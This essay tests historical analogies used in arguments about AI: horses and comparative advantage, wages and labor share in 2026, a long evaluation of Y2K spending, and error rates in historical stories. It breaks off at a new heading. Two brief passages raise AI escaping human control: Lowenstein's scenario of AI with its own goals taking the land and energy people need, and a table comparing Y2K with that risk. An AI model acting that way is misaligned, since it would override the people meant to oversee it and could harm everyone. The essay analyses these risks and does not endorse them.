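A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other work to do it than someone else would. Everyone has a comparative advantage in something, even people who are worse than a machine at every task. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* shows that horses also had a comparative advantage.

| | Plowing per day | Hauling per day | Hauling given up to plow an acre |
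|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 1 acre | 5 ton-miles | 5 ton-miles |
| Tractor | 5 acres | 50 ton-miles | 10 ton-miles |

The tractor is better at both jobs, but the horse gives up less hauling for each acre it plows. A farmer who has one of each, three acres to plow, and customers for any spare hauling should let the horse plow one of the acres. This frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles. If hauling earns 5 cents a ton-mile, the horse adds 50 cents to the day's income. If the horse costs 60 cents a day to keep, the farmer does better without it, despite its comparative advantage in plowing.

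*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a post on Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, defends the hopeful view with an example in which a unit of compute can provide a medical appointment worth $1,000 and a human doctor can provide one worth $200. The same unit could instead do electrical engineering worth $2,000. Using it for medicine would give up $1,000 of value, so the human doctor gets the patient and can earn up to $200.

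This depends on compute staying scarce. Suppose companies build so much of it that one more unit adds only $25 of value wherever it is used. An AI appointment would then cost $25. If patients value it as much as five human appointments, a human appointment can't sell for more than $5. A doctor who sees one patient an hour would again earn the clerk's $10,000 a year, despite still having a comparative advantage in medicine.

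Smith replies that compute will never become that cheap, because more AI makes society richer, which raises demand for AI. He is partly right, since the price of compute in Restrepo's basic model falls but settles above zero. The price rises over time only if AI also speeds up science, which makes each unit of compute more productive. Neither result shows whether the price would be high enough to keep a doctor's wage above subsistence.

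Smith claims only that good jobs are possible. He argues that they will last if something limits AI but not people, such as a shortage of chips. If AI competes with people for energy and land, its owners might bid up prices until ordinary people can't afford food, so he wants laws to stop data centers from taking too much of either. He thinks horses lost a similar competition, mainly for city land and for the time people spent caring for them. Most American horses were on farms, so city land can't have been the main reason, but farm horses needed a great deal of cropland for feed.

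### Can people do more than horses could?

People can do many more kinds of work than horses can. *What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok, 2025) argues that this makes AI a poor substitute for people, whereas engines were "pretty much just 100x better" at everything horses did. If AI is a thousand times better than people at one job but only twice as good at another, people can specialize in the second.

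The history in this argument is wrong. For decades, engines were far better than horses at some farm jobs and useless at others. Horses specialized in the work tractors could not do, which delayed their decline by a couple of decades but did not prevent it.

Tabarrok makes a stronger argument when he says that people can use new technology and that a horse "can't drive a tractor". Horses did benefit from some inventions. By one estimate, a horse could pull fifty times as much weight on a canal as on a road. But horses could never switch to running the machines that replaced them, as people often have. Whether people can keep doing so depends on whether AI also learns to run the machines.

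Brynjolfsson and McAfee correctly predicted in 2015 that machines would not take over from human workers within a decade. They also thought people's mental advantages over machines, such as common sense and useful new ideas, might be greater than their physical ones. That looks much less plausible now that AI does so much writing and programming. Clark judged better in 2006, when he noticed that computers replaced calculation more easily than shelf-stacking.

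Being able to do a wide range of tasks can protect people well, but only until machines can do all of them. Suppose a product takes ten steps and machines do nine. Output then depends on how fast people do the tenth, so their work is very valuable. Once machines can do that step too, people compete with them at every step. This is why Korinek, in *The economics of transformative AI*, expects automation to help wages up to some threshold, after which they could collapse. He adds that technology created jobs in the past because human labor was the bottleneck, and that no economic law requires this to continue.

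Wages may not fall suddenly. In Restrepo's model, they drop abruptly if inventing the right software is the last obstacle to automation. If the software exists but computing power is scarce, machines take over gradually and workers have time to move to other work.

### Will people pay for human company?

People may want some things only from other people. Brynjolfsson and McAfee give theater, sport, teaching and the welcome at a favorite bar as examples, and think this preference is the strongest reason human work will not disappear soon. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, also discusses such work, which it calls the "relational sector", as something that could stay scarce.

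Workers could earn more than they do now even if demand for human services made up only a small part of the economy. Suppose total income is $100 and workers get $50 of it. If AI raises total income to $1,000 and people spend a tenth of that on human services, workers get $100, twice as much as before, although their share has fallen from 50 to 10 percent.

But people may care less about human service than they expect. Restrepo asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if a tireless AI could match the best in the world, or keep a sick child from a better AI doctor for the sake of the "human touch". He is probably right about medicine but less convincing about sport, where much of the interest is in what a human body can do.

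Some jobs have to be done by a horse too, such as racing and entertaining children at parties, but they support far fewer horses than plowing and hauling once did. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that nothing ensures there will be as many jobs that require a human as people who want them.

### Can owners and voters avoid it?

Unlike horses, people can own the machines that replace them. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse while most people become much better off, because they will have income from investments and other sources. Their company, Mechanize, has an interest in automation, which gives them a reason to be optimistic, but the point is sound because people with enough other income can live well even if their wages fall below subsistence.

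But most people own very little. Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of a society generally has little more than 5 percent of its wealth. If all income came from wealth and everyone earned the same return, people in that half would average about a tenth of the mean income. The economy would have to grow roughly tenfold before their average income matched today's mean, and the many with no savings would still get nothing.

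Voters could change this. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil revenue since the 1980s, $1,884 each in 2014, through a fund that voters approved by two to one. A government could pay a dividend from AI in the same way, but it would need new taxes because modern tax systems rely heavily on wages. It also couldn't tax companies outside its reach, which is a problem for countries that use AI but don't own much of it. Still, the right to vote is the biggest difference between people and horses, and between today's workers and the Luddites, most of whom didn't have it.

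The historian Matthew Lowenstein describes a different danger, in which AI systems have their own goals and decide for themselves how to use land and energy. He points out that people like horses, but not enough to keep setting aside huge areas of land to feed them. An AI might likewise have nothing against people and still not leave them enough to live on. Votes and shares would do little to protect people if the AI could ignore them. But this is a claim about whether people will control AI, which can't be determined from the price of human labor.

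### What horses add to the argument

The upkeep condition is a matter of accounting and doesn't depend on what happened to horses. The same is true of Restrepo's ceiling on wages and Barnett's equation.

The history of horses is a useful reply to people who say that human work can't lose its value. Demand for horses grew for most of a century while engines improved, and then it fell almost to nothing. So even if machines raise demand for a kind of worker for a long time, they may not always do so. Wages have mostly risen over the past two centuries, when machines needed people to run them. That is good evidence about the effects of such machines, but weaker evidence about machines that can run without people.

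Horses are a poor guide to timing. Software can spread much faster than tractors did, while robots and data centers may not.

### What the 2026 figures show

Pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Commerce Department figures in Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The year is on track to be the only one since 1929 in which workers got less than half. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that corporate profits reached a record share.

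AI can't have caused most of the fall in labor's share of national income, because the fall began two decades before the current kind of AI. On a different official measure, the share was 52.8 percent in the second quarter, also a record low. Barr, a Federal Reserve official, said in a November speech that this share had stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began falling in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

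Workers' total pay can rise even when their share of income falls. If their share drops from 51 to 49.6 percent while total income grows 4 percent, their total pay rises by about 1 percent. Something similar happened in Britain during Engels' pause.

Productivity has grown at a moderate pace. It rose 2.1 percent between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, according to the first official estimate, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The bureau has since raised its estimate of growth within the quarter from an annual rate of 3.6 percent to 4.9 percent, which by itself would lift the yearly figure to about 2.4 percent. Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026) says strong productivity could explain why employers added only 63,000 jobs a month in a growing economy. Employment then fell in November,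 though economists treated that as a blip.

Leontief warned against reading too much into output per worker. If a telephone exchange replaces its operators with automatic switches, calls per operator rise until the last operator leaves. By the same measure, horses became more productive as tractors replaced them, because the harvest per remaining horse went up. High output per worker can mean workers have become more valuable or that employers need fewer of them.

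Studies of particular jobs are more informative, and two careful ones from 2025 disagree. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen) used American payroll records and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen 13 percent relative to other jobs. Older workers in the same occupations were not affected. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found almost no effect on pay or hours. Both studies predate the current AI models.

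The American result resembles what happened to horses in that employers may stop hiring beginners before they dismiss anyone, just as breeders cut back years before most working horses were gone. But the cut in breeding meant that fewer horses were born, while a 23-year-old who can't find work as a programmer can look for a different job.

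## Was Y2K a false alarm or a disaster prevented?

Y2K was a serious problem in some systems and a false alarm about many others. Large organizations ran payrolls, taxes and bank accounts on software that would have gone wrong without repairs. The fear that electricity, transport and everyday devices would fail together was mostly mistaken, and many of the people studying the problem had dropped that fear before the end of 1999. Small firms and countries that prepared little had few problems, which suggests that a good deal of the money spent on preparations was wasted, though nobody knows how much.

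### Two digits for a year

In 1992, Mary Bandar, a 104-year-old from Winona in the United States, was invited to join a class of four-year-olds. A computer had stored her year of birth as 88 and subtracted it from 92 to get an age of 4. In the public lecture *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, Thomas (2017) gives this as an early sign of the trouble to come. Thomas led the accountancy firm Deloitte's international Y2K work for several years, so he has a stake in whether the threat was real, but he explains the technical problem well.

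Before 2000 this mistake affected only the very old, but afterwards it could affect nearly everyone. For a person born in 1965, a program would calculate 99 − 65 = 34 in 1999 and 00 − 65 = −65 a year later. It might then stop, reject the record, or ignore the minus sign and treat a 35-year-old as a pensioner. Because 00 comes before 99, programs would also sort new records among the oldest ones and treat a credit card expiring in 00 as long out of date.

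Programmers in the 1960s had good reasons for using two digits for the year. Storage was very expensive, and they often kept data on punched cards with only 80 columns. Alan Greenspan, who later ran the US Federal Reserve, wrote such programs himself and told Congress that he had never imagined they would last more than a few years. A smaller problem was that 2000 was a leap year. Century years usually aren't leap years, but every fourth one is. Programmers who knew only the first part of that rule got 2000 wrong, while those who thought every fourth year was a leap year got it right by luck.

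Some people saw the problem early but were overruled. In *The Millennium Bug*, Anderson (1999) describes working at a British bank in 1986 as it installed new branch software. His boss pointed out that the software used two-digit years, so 180-day deposits would start to fail 180 days before the millennium, followed by 90-day deposits and finally ordinary accounts. Senior managers replied that the board had approved the plan and would tolerate no opposition. The boss resigned, and the bank later spent a fortune on repairs.

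### The repairs and the bill

The most thorough repair was to store all four digits of the year, but then every program and company that exchanged the data had to change too. A cheaper method, windowing, kept two digits and added a rule for guessing the century. A program might read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. This only postponed the problem until dates passed the end of the window. Many organizations replaced their systems. Others set the clock back some years and put up with the wrong date.

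Finding the faults was often harder than fixing them. Thomas once asked the computing directors of 60 departments in a large British company whether they could rebuild their key systems without introducing errors, and none was confident that they could. Programmers had made years of undocumented changes to their own copies and then left.

The United States spent about $100 billion on Y2K, according to a Commerce Department estimate in the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). The same report gives higher estimates from two research companies, $134 billion from one and $150 billion to $225 billion from the other. The committee also found worldwide figures of $320 billion and $500 billion, the second from a *Newsweek* journalist. Thomas gives a range of $300 billion to $500 billion but admits it is "not well evidenced".

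Companies would have spent some of this money on new computers a few years later anyway. But for some companies the spending was a burden. Lamonts, a chain of 38 department stores in the Pacific Northwest, filed for bankruptcy protection and blamed slow sales and unexpected Y2K costs. It had spent $10 million on new cash registers and other equipment.

### What people forecast

Anderson, by then a computer scientist at Cambridge, gave the university his forecast in July 1998. He put the chance of serious national disruption in Britain, such as a power cut of more than 48 hours or a failure of the banking system, at about 5 percent. He gave 15 percent to lesser disruption, such as local utilities failing in some places, 60 percent to indirect harm from business failures abroad, and 20 percent to no measurable damage to the economy. He meant the 5 percent only as a rough order of magnitude,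 enough to justify a contingency plan. He had bought a secluded country house with a wood stove and a well in 1996, partly because of the bug.

Other forecasters were gloomier. The research company Forrester predicted that 300 of the world's largest corporations would have serious failures in critical systems, according to Archives of IT, a British computing history site. The most frightening forecasts were about embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps, power stations and medical equipment. Nobody could check them all, and a chip often could not be repaired without replacing the device around it.

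In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2 to 3 percent of embedded chips to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, after more testing, the forecast had fallen to 0.001 percent. Thomas cites an estimate that the world had 7 billion embedded systems in 1996. By that estimate, the expected failures fell from 140–210 million to 70,000. Tests at the food company Kraft help explain the drop. Of 832 factory controllers, only about 83 used dates, and about three of those had a fault.

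Official forecasts grew calmer as a result. From September 1999, the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), set up under the United Nations, predicted few or no serious disruptions. Many people doubted this. One analyst told Computerworld that it was "ridiculous" to think Italy and Spain were suddenly ready, when experts had considered them far behind six months earlier. A private British body advised travelers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year.

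The public was calm too, at least in the countries that had spent the most. Ipsos' *Anticipated Impact of Millennium Y2K Bug Across Different Countries* (1999), a poll taken that December, found that only 2 percent of Americans and 4 percent of Britons with an opinion expected serious, widespread disruption. In both countries, more than 60 percent expected little or no economic damage. By then, only a minority fit the popular story that experts and the public were waiting for planes to fall from the sky.

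### The Cambridge survey

Anderson published his paper on 11 December 1999, three weeks before the outcome was known. By then Cambridge had checked the systems of more than a hundred departments and colleges, whose work included treating patients, running hotels and particle accelerators, and flying aircraft for aerial photography. He concluded that none of the faults found so far would have seriously disrupted the university's operations if it had ignored them until January.

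Most of the affected machines, mainly personal computers, only needed their dates reset. Some would print a wrong date that nobody used. For instance, a 24-hour heart recorder would misdate its tape, but doctors relied on a report written straight after the recording. A few devices had to be replaced, including laboratory counters, burglar alarms and door-entry systems, though a locksmith can cheaply replace a door-entry system with an ordinary metal lock in half an hour.

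The evidence from Cambridge is some of the best that the alarm was exaggerated. However, major equipment such as MRI scanners would have failed without new software, which the manufacturers had already delivered. Cambridge could therefore have done little itself and still been fine, because others had done the work.

### What failed

The Senate committee heard of hundreds of faults but no serious disruption. A bank's error delayed $50 million in Medicare payments by a day. Eight hundred slot machines in Delaware shut down. Some shops charged customers' credit cards repeatedly for one purchase because they had not installed a free upgrade. Police in Hong Kong had trouble with their breath-testing machines. Thomas adds that a customer in New York State was billed $91,250 for a rented film, which is $2.50 a day for a hundred years.

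The committee's thirteen-page appendix is a weak basis for counting Y2K failures, because the committee compiled it partly from news reports and could not verify each incident or tie it firmly to the bug. The appendix lists a short power cut in Carson City without stating a cause. Several other entries describe damage caused by Y2K repairs. In Milwaukee, a telephone company's new Y2K-ready software filled the government pages of the directory with errors, and the company had to reprint them.

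People who defend the repairs sometimes exaggerate the failures. Thomas lists "15 nuclear reactor shut-downs" in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States, but the Senate appendix lists none. It lists minor faults in non-safety systems at seven nuclear plants and problems with non-critical computers at two Spanish ones. Its most serious nuclear entry is a fault in Ukraine that cut a plant's output by 45 percent.

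### The screening error in Sheffield

The most harmful failure on record was at the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield, England, where a computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women being screened for Down's syndrome from 4 January to 24 May 2000. The risk rises with the mother's age, and the hospital wrongly told 150 women that theirs was low, according to *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*, The Independent's report on an official inquiry. One of them, Jane Green, was first told that her odds were 1 in 1,320. The hospital later revised them to 1 in 80, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Down's syndrome risks*.

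Four of the women gave birth to children with Down's syndrome, and two others had late abortions. The inquiry blamed the millennium bug directly, so the evidence for this case is much stronger than for most of those in the Senate appendix. The error deprived the women of the chance of an earlier diagnostic test and of time to decide what to do, though it did not cause the syndrome itself.

Accounts differ on how the error was discovered. Thomas says that a health visitor noticed an unusual number of babies with Down's syndrome. The Independent says that a routine audit found the error, which fits the dates better. Women took the test between the 14th and 18th weeks of pregnancy, so even those tested on the first day of the error were only about 34 to 38 weeks pregnant when it ended, and hardly any of the babies would have been born by then.

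Staff had noticed that the results looked odd, but they trusted the software, which had worked well for years, and assumed that a different mix of women was being tested. Errors like this are a serious problem for fix on failure, the policy of repairing a system only if it breaks. A program that keeps producing believable wrong answers may run for months before anyone looks into it, whereas a dead cash register gets attention within minutes.

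### The countries and firms that did little

Some countries and firms made far fewer repairs than others. This created a natural experiment, a comparison that no researcher arranged. If neglecting the bug was dangerous, the countries and firms that did so should have suffered more.

The Australian economist John Quiggin predicted in 1999 that the bug might never cause serious problems. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) uses the experience of places that did little to prepare to argue that most of the spending was wasted. Italy's official Y2K committee did not meet until February 1999, and its head estimated a few months before the deadline that only 15 percent of Italians knew what the bug was. Italy had plenty of computers and came through without serious trouble. So did most of the small businesses, schools and poorer countries that had done little.

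Quiggin also argues that people could have known this in advance. Many organizations began their 2000 financial year in 1999, so their software was already handling the new dates. The Gartner Group, a consultancy, had predicted that 35 percent of failures would happen in 1999, which implied nearly twice as many later. Since no critical system was reported to have failed in 1999, Quiggin reasoned that the best forecast for 2000 was also zero.

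That was a sound reason to expect few problems at the new year and to stop adding repairs late in 1999. It is much weaker evidence that the earlier repairs were unnecessary, because many large companies had aimed to finish theirs by December 1998. Quiggin also points out that earlier leap years had caused no publicized trouble, but Thomas quotes a case from the end of 1996 in which a control program at an aluminum plant could not handle the 366th day of the year. The program shut down the plant and damaged equipment. A sister plant in Tasmania avoided the same problem only because someone warned its staff in time.

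Quiggin's explanation for the overspending is convincing. A manager who waited to fix systems until they failed could save some money, but would be blamed, and perhaps sued, if anything broke. Repairing everything in advance was safe for the manager, since a quiet January would look like success. Quiggin thinks this is why the English-speaking countries, where people sue more readily over negligence, spent so heavily. He says Australia spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars and then accounted for it in a self-congratulatory 17-page report, with no attempt to compare costs and benefits.

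### Were the unprepared really unprepared?

The usual reply is that those who did nothing benefited from other people's work. The Conversation makes this argument, saying that suppliers sent out repairs worldwide, but gives little evidence. Cambridge's scanners are better evidence. Yet a supplier's repair only helps customers who install it, and it could not fix software that a bank or tax office had written for itself. The shops that charged cards repeatedly had not installed the repair, and neither had the managers of some government buildings in Kazakhstan, where the lifts and air conditioning failed. Those failures were annoying rather than disastrous, which supports Quiggin.

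Another reply is that the late starters caught up. In 1996, repairs cost an estimated $1 to $2 per line of code. Better tools eventually cut this to a few pennies, according to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, so a country that started late could spend very little and still do much of the work. Quiggin asks why Australia did not also wait. That is a fair question for every country except the pioneers, since somebody had to pay for the tools first.

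Italy also spent money preparing for Y2K in 1999. Thomas quotes estimates that it spent $97 per telephone line that year, compared with $195 in the United States. Telephone lines are a rough stand-in for the number of computer systems. The 1999 figures understate the gap, because the Americans had done most of their work earlier. The research company behind these figures put total American spending at $134 billion, or nearly $780 per line. If Italy spent little before 1999, its total per line was closer to an eighth of the American one than to half.

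Quiggin himself says that Italy concentrated on critical systems, so it is a poor example of a country that did nothing. It is a fairly good test of the policy he recommends, which is to repair the systems that must not fail and leave the rest. The policy seems to have worked. The country kept running, although courthouse computers failed in Naples and Venice, a court in Bari lost its 1999 data, and about 20 small towns had problems.

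The Senate committee gives more reasons why few failures were reported abroad. Many countries set their computers' clocks back. The committee says most repairs outside the United States were temporary ones of this kind, though it gives no count. Other countries switched to manual work, and the appendix has many examples, including customs offices in Grenada and a power station in Kazakhstan. Countries also left some failures unreported. Thirty-two told the international center that they had no incidents, although reliable news services had reported some there.

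These explanations show that the bug was real in places that seemed to escape it. But they also support Quiggin's argument, because setting back a clock or working by hand for a week is far cheaper than checking every device in advance. If thousands of firms fixed their faults so quickly that nobody heard about them, fix on failure worked for those firms. Under-reporting can hide small faults such as a broken payroll program, but people would have noticed a week without electricity.

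### The systems that could not wait

None of this shows that a large bank or government department could have done the same. Small firms mostly used standard software and could keep accounts on paper for a while, which was not possible for a tax office with millions of accounts.

Engineers could find out what an unrepaired machine would do in 2000 by turning its clock forward. In 1997, Chrysler set the clocks at a car factory to 31 December 1999. The security system let nobody in or out, and the time clocks stopped working, so the company could not have paid its staff. A Swedish nuclear plant ran a similar test in 1998, and its computers shut down the reactor. Thomas describes both tests, which are the strongest evidence that Y2K was a real problem. They show how particular machines would have failed, but not how long repairs would have taken afterwards.

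The UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000) reports that the Ministry of Defence found more than 30,000 vulnerable systems, of which about 1,700 were critical. Thirty-five percent needed fixing and 18 percent needed major work. According to the same report, the tax office spent £30 million and estimated that a failure could have cost up to ten times as much. At the top of that estimate, the repairs were worth making if the chance of failure without them was more than one in ten. The departments were justifying their own spending, so the estimate may be too high. But for a system that calculates with two-digit years every day, the chance of failure without repairs was probably well above one in ten.

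Quiggin largely agrees. His 2005 article exempts "mission-critical systems requiring continuous real-time availability" from fix on failure. In *Y2K*, a blog post for the 25th anniversary, he retells both sides' stories, and in the comments he accepts that the repairs were a success for programmers at large organizations with such systems. He had sat on the board of a government body that mostly published reports, where the official advice included checking the microwave ovens. One of the programmers who replied to him had worked on software for medical laboratories and found faults that would have affected patients. Quiggin and the programmer are probably both right about the systems they knew.

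Quiggin and a commenter still disagree about systems in between, such as the software that calculates capital gains tax. Quiggin thinks errors there are common and people can correct them afterwards, while the commenter thinks correcting millions of them would have cost more than preventing them. Nobody studied this properly at the time, so there is no good estimate of how much of the $100 billion was wasted.

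### The prevention paradox

When people prevent a disaster, the danger can look unreal afterwards, because others see the expense but no disaster. This is called the prevention paradox, and many Y2K programmers feel they are its victims.

The paradox explains why a quiet January doesn't prove that Y2K was a false alarm, but it isn't evidence that there was a danger. Both sides would expect a quiet January, the repairers because they did the repairs and the skeptics because few repairs were needed. Deciding between them takes other evidence, such as tests on unrepaired machines and the record of places that did little. The tests suggest that large critical systems needed the repairs, while the record of small firms suggests that most other systems didn't.

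The Senate committee concluded that the spending was "indeed necessary". It had held 35 hearings urging people to prepare, so it was judging its own work, and it relied mainly on what people had believed in 1998 and early 1999. Those beliefs can justify a decision made in 1998, but they cannot show that the money was well spent in hindsight. By the committee's own account, the forecast for embedded chips had collapsed before the end of 1999.

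### Is AI risk another Y2K?

Pinker is right that the countries and small businesses that prepared little did much better than experts expected. But most of them did not depend on the kind of software that banks and tax offices used, and some had made more repairs than outsiders realized. His explanation, that the warnings came from a human taste for tales of doom, fits the people who stockpiled food for the end of civilization but not the engineers who watched a factory's doors lock.

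Even if Y2K had been a pure false alarm, that would be little evidence of whether a different warning is false. It is more useful to ask how people learned which Y2K fears were exaggerated. They tested the machines, and within a year the expected failure rate for embedded chips fell by a factor of at least 2,000. The table compares Y2K with two dangers that people now liken to it, on this point and three others.

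| | Y2K | Software flaws that AI can find | AI that escapes human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 1 January 2000 for many failures | None, since an attacker may find a flaw on any day | None that anyone can date |
| Repair | Known in principle for every system | A separate patch for each flaw | No fully reliable method |
| Who pays for neglect | Mostly the owner of the system | The owner and its customers | Potentially everyone |
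| Test | Turn the clock forward | Try the attack, then try it again after the patch | Test today's models, which may differ from later ones |

The last column has little in common with the first. This counts equally against using Y2K to dismiss the danger and using it to reassure people that experts will fix things in time. Developers can test a model for dangerous behavior, but they can't test its successors in advance the way Y2K programmers tested future dates, by setting the clock forward. A skeptic may fairly answer that fears nobody can test are also easier to exaggerate. Y2K supports that point, since the wildest forecasts were about the chips that were hardest to check.

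The incentives also differ. Y2K managers overspent because they faced no personal penalty for being too cautious. An AI company that delays a model to make it safer may lose customers to a competitor, so its managers have a reason to do too little about safety. Quiggin's explanation may apply better to commentators and officials, who seldom face consequences for a wrong warning.

### Is it a model for preventing disasters?

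In the more hopeful comparison, governments and companies saw a danger coming and dealt with it together. The International Y2K Cooperation Center, which worked with officials in more than 170 countries, hoped that its success could be repeated on other global problems. But it attributed that success to a common threat with an immovable deadline and to countries' dependence on one another. Every country gained by repairing its own computers, whatever its rivals did, whereas a country that slows its work on AI may fall behind one that does not. This makes cooperation on AI harder to achieve and maintain.

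Information sharing is easier to copy. Early on, each hospital in Britain had to write to the same equipment makers and received the same evasive replies. The agency responsible for medical devices refused to run a general clearing house for such information because it could not verify it. In October 1998 the United States passed a law that limited companies' liability for what they disclosed in good faith about their Y2K problems. AI companies might be more open about dangerous faults if disclosure carried less legal risk, though such a law could also protect careless companies.

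### The flaws that AI finds

Dash's comparison in *Y2K 2.0* fits better than the other two. When AI finds flaws in software, organizations have to patch them before attackers use them. As with Y2K, the flaws are spread through software that few people fully understand, and a supplier's patch can protect many customers at once.

A cyberattack differs greatly from the Y2K bug because it is deliberate. The bug struck on known dates, whereas an attacker looks for systems that people have forgotten and may stay hidden after getting in. Fix on failure was reasonable for a small firm's accounts in 2000, but it is a poor policy for a flaw that lets someone steal those accounts unnoticed. Even the accidental fault at the Sheffield hospital went unnoticed for a long time.

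Hurried repairs are dangerous too. On the night of the rollover to 2000, a faulty Y2K repair stopped the Pentagon from processing satellite intelligence for two and a half hours and left it with very little data for several days.

Dash is therefore right to want urgent work, but the Y2K record does not support patching everything at once. The organizations with the most to lose had years to test their repairs, and they still made mistakes. With less time, it makes sense to start with essential systems that attackers can reach, and to keep a manual fallback during patching.

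## How often are stories like these distorted?

Nobody appears to have counted the errors in the historical stories used in arguments about AI. The closest measurements, from business books and medical journals, show that errors are common enough to make checking worthwhile, but neither gives an error rate that applies to stories like Kodak's.

There are plenty of historical comparisons to count. *False Parallels*, a conference talk (Finn, 2025), points to *Guardian* articles and Reddit threads that liken AI to the Industrial Revolution or the printing press. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. The review aimed to map those lessons, not to check the history behind them.

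Checking these stories for distortion would take a lot of judgment. Two of the works that Hatz reviewed are about secrecy in early nuclear research. Grace found that the physicist Leó Szilárd's campaign for secrecy had limited or ambiguous success at best, though it made physicists more aware of how others might use their work. Ord stressed that Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security, and concluded that secrecy would gain little time for work on AI safety. Both could have every fact right, so anyone counting errors would have to decide whether either had left out something that changes the lesson.

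### Why four stories cannot give a rate

People have checked the stories about Kodak, the Luddites, horses and Y2K because they are famous and because somebody suspected a mistake. This selection can make errors look far more common than they are. Suppose there are 1,000 historical stories about technology, and 200 are seriously wrong. Critics examine half of the wrong ones and one in fifty of the others in their writing. Their readers would see 100 wrong stories and 16 sound ones, an error rate of 86 percent, although only 20 percent of all the stories are wrong.

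Even a random sample of four stories would be too small to show how often such stories are distorted. If half of all such stories were wrong, all four in the sample would be wrong one time in sixteen.

### The 77 disruptions

The best test of a large set of business stories concerns Clayton Christensen's theory of disruptive innovation, which people often use to explain Kodak. In the theory, established companies keep improving their products for their best customers until the products are better than most people need. A newcomer then offers something simpler and cheaper. The established companies could respond but don't, and lose the market.

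Christensen and his coauthor Michael Raynor illustrated the theory of disruptive innovation with dozens of cases in two books. In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, King and Baatartogtokh (2015) took 77 of these cases and surveyed and interviewed at least one expert on each. They promised the experts anonymity and did not mention the theory until the end of the conversation. According to a later account of the study, *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, 58 percent of the experts were academics and 18 percent had written book-length histories outside universities. The others were financial analysts or people from the industries.

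According to the experts, the established companies had been steadily improving their products in 53 of the 77 cases. They had the means to respond in 47 and floundered in 48, but they had gone beyond what customers needed in only 17. One doctor asked what that would mean for surgery ("too little risk of death?") when the researchers asked whether it had happened before less invasive methods arrived.

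Only seven cases, or 9 percent, had all four parts. The other stories were not necessarily false, since a company may really have lost its market to a newcomer without ever having made its product too good. Only 17 cases had that part, so no more than 17 could have had all four. The parts also had little to do with one another. If they had been independent, four or five cases would have had all four by chance, which is not far below seven.

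The magazine later published replies by Vázquez Sampere, Bienenstock and Zuckerman in *Debating Disruptive Innovation*. Vázquez Sampere objected that the theory has more than four parts, that more than 40 articles had already tested it, and that 79 experts (82 in the later account) were too few for 77 industries. The objection about the experts is the best of these, because most cases must have depended on one person's opinion, and nobody could check whether a second expert would have agreed. The objection about the four parts works against the theory, because adding requirements can only lower the number of cases that meet all of them.

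Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) makes the fairer point that the researchers took the theory very literally. The claim that successful companies often underestimate cheap rivals doesn't depend on all four parts of the theory. King and Baatartogtokh accept this weaker claim. They think the theory is useful as a warning but doesn't predict what most companies will do.

The 9 percent figure can't be used to estimate how often stories used in arguments about AI are distorted. It measures how well a particular explanation fits, so it has more to do with wrong causes than with wrong facts. Christensen and Raynor had also chosen the cases as examples, which should have favored the theory. People who tell stories in arguments about AI choose favorable examples too, but most aren't testing a theory with four defined parts.

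### Misquotation in medical journals

Medical researchers have measured how often papers cite sources that don't support their claims. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies in which researchers checked a total of about 32,000 quotations against their sources. A quotation here means any claim with a cited source, whether or not it repeats the source's words.

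About 16.9 percent of the quotations were wrong in some way, and 8.0 percent of all quotations had a major error, which usually meant that the source did not support the claim at all. A minor error might be writing "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The error rate has not changed noticeably since the 1980s. It varied so much between studies that a new study could plausibly find anything from 5 to 46 percent.

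The average depends partly on how the researchers counted. Some of the 46 studies reported how many references they had checked but not how many times the papers used each one. Baethge and Jergas assumed 1.56 uses per reference, the average in studies that gave both numbers. If a study found 20 errors among 100 references, they would divide by 156 and get about 13 percent instead of 20. Their earlier review, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), gave a total error rate of 25.4 percent. Using the new method on the same older studies gives 17.0 percent, so the lower figure in 2025 does not mean that authors have become more careful.

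Medical authors have to name their sources, which editors and reviewers can look up, while people who use stories like these in arguments about AI often name none. Baethge and Jergas also left out studies of advertisements and websites, where many of the stories about Kodak and the Luddites appear. The error rate is therefore probably higher outside medical journals, though nobody has shown how much higher.

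A story that passes through several writers also has more chances to go wrong. If each of five writers relied only on the one before and had an 8 percent chance of introducing a serious error, the last version would have a 34 percent chance of containing at least one. Real retellings are less regular, and a careful writer may correct an earlier mistake. But even an accurate quotation repeats an error if the source is wrong, and the medical studies did not test whether the sources were right.

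### Manure, faster horses and five computers

Three shorter items often appear beside the four main stories, and all are doubtful. The first known source for each is much later than the event it describes.

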